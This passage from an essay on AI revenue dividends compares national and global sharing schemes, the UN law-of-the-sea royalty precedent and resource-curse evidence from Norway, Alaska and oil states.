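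Supporters of a national dividend can reply that states have the courts and tax offices to collect the tax, and that no authority can collect one for the whole world. If a state shares the companies' costs, part of what it collects is also a return on its own taxpayers' money. These are good reasons for national governments to collect the money, but they don't show that each country's residents should keep all of it.

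If each country taxed AI sales to its own customers and paid its own residents, more countries would receive something. But each country's revenue would depend on its purchases, so a country whose people wrote a great deal of the web but bought little AI would still get little. The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit people everywhere, but at Nvidia's current profits it would raise only about 23 cents per person a year.

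The 1982 United Nations convention on the law of the sea contains a closer precedent. Countries keep control of the oil they extract from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore, but they must share some of its value with other members. They pay nothing for the first five years of production at a site, 1 percent in the sixth year, and a percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7 percent. An international authority distributes the money, with particular regard to the poorest countries. But the United States has never joined the convention, and no country appears to have paid anything yet.

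A country could also share the money without a treaty. If the United States sent a tenth of the $280 billion to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each recipient would get about $35 and each American would give up $82. Voters sometimes accept transfers on this scale. Norway's 2026 budget proposal included 85 billion kroner for Ukraine, about 15 percent of planned spending from the fund, though concern for Norway's own security was part of the reason.

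### Governments that live on one industry

Oil states are a warning for any government that expects a large income from AI. A government that gets most of its money from one industry has a strong reason to protect that industry and less reason to satisfy its taxpayers. Kaznacheev gives the example of Iran, where oil revenue largely pays for repression.

The evidence that oil itself causes this is mixed. Using data from 113 countries, Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, which would leave oil as a large share of its exports even if oil did no political harm. Norway was already a democracy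 with a broad tax system when it found oil, and it has remained one.

Alaska's experience partly supports a milder version of the worry. The state has no income tax, and the draw from its fund covers about two thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely. When money is short, they reduce the dividend. But the fund owns shares and property around the world, so Alaska now depends much less on oil companies than it did when oil supplied about 85 percent of state revenue.

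Kaznacheev also argues that the dividend leads residents to monitor how the state manages its resource wealth, because each has a stake in it. This oversight probably works best when the fund invests outside the industry that pays for it. If Americans received a dividend from a fund that had to keep its AI shares, voters would have the same reason as the government to oppose safety rules that reduced the companies' profits.

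The United States would not soon depend on such a fund. A payout of $280 billion would equal about 5 percent of federal spending outside defence and interest, whereas Norway's fund pays for more than a quarter of government spending there. The risk of dependence would be greater if AI replaced so many workers that the fund had to make up for lost payroll taxes. A small country that was home to one very large AI company could become dependent much sooner.
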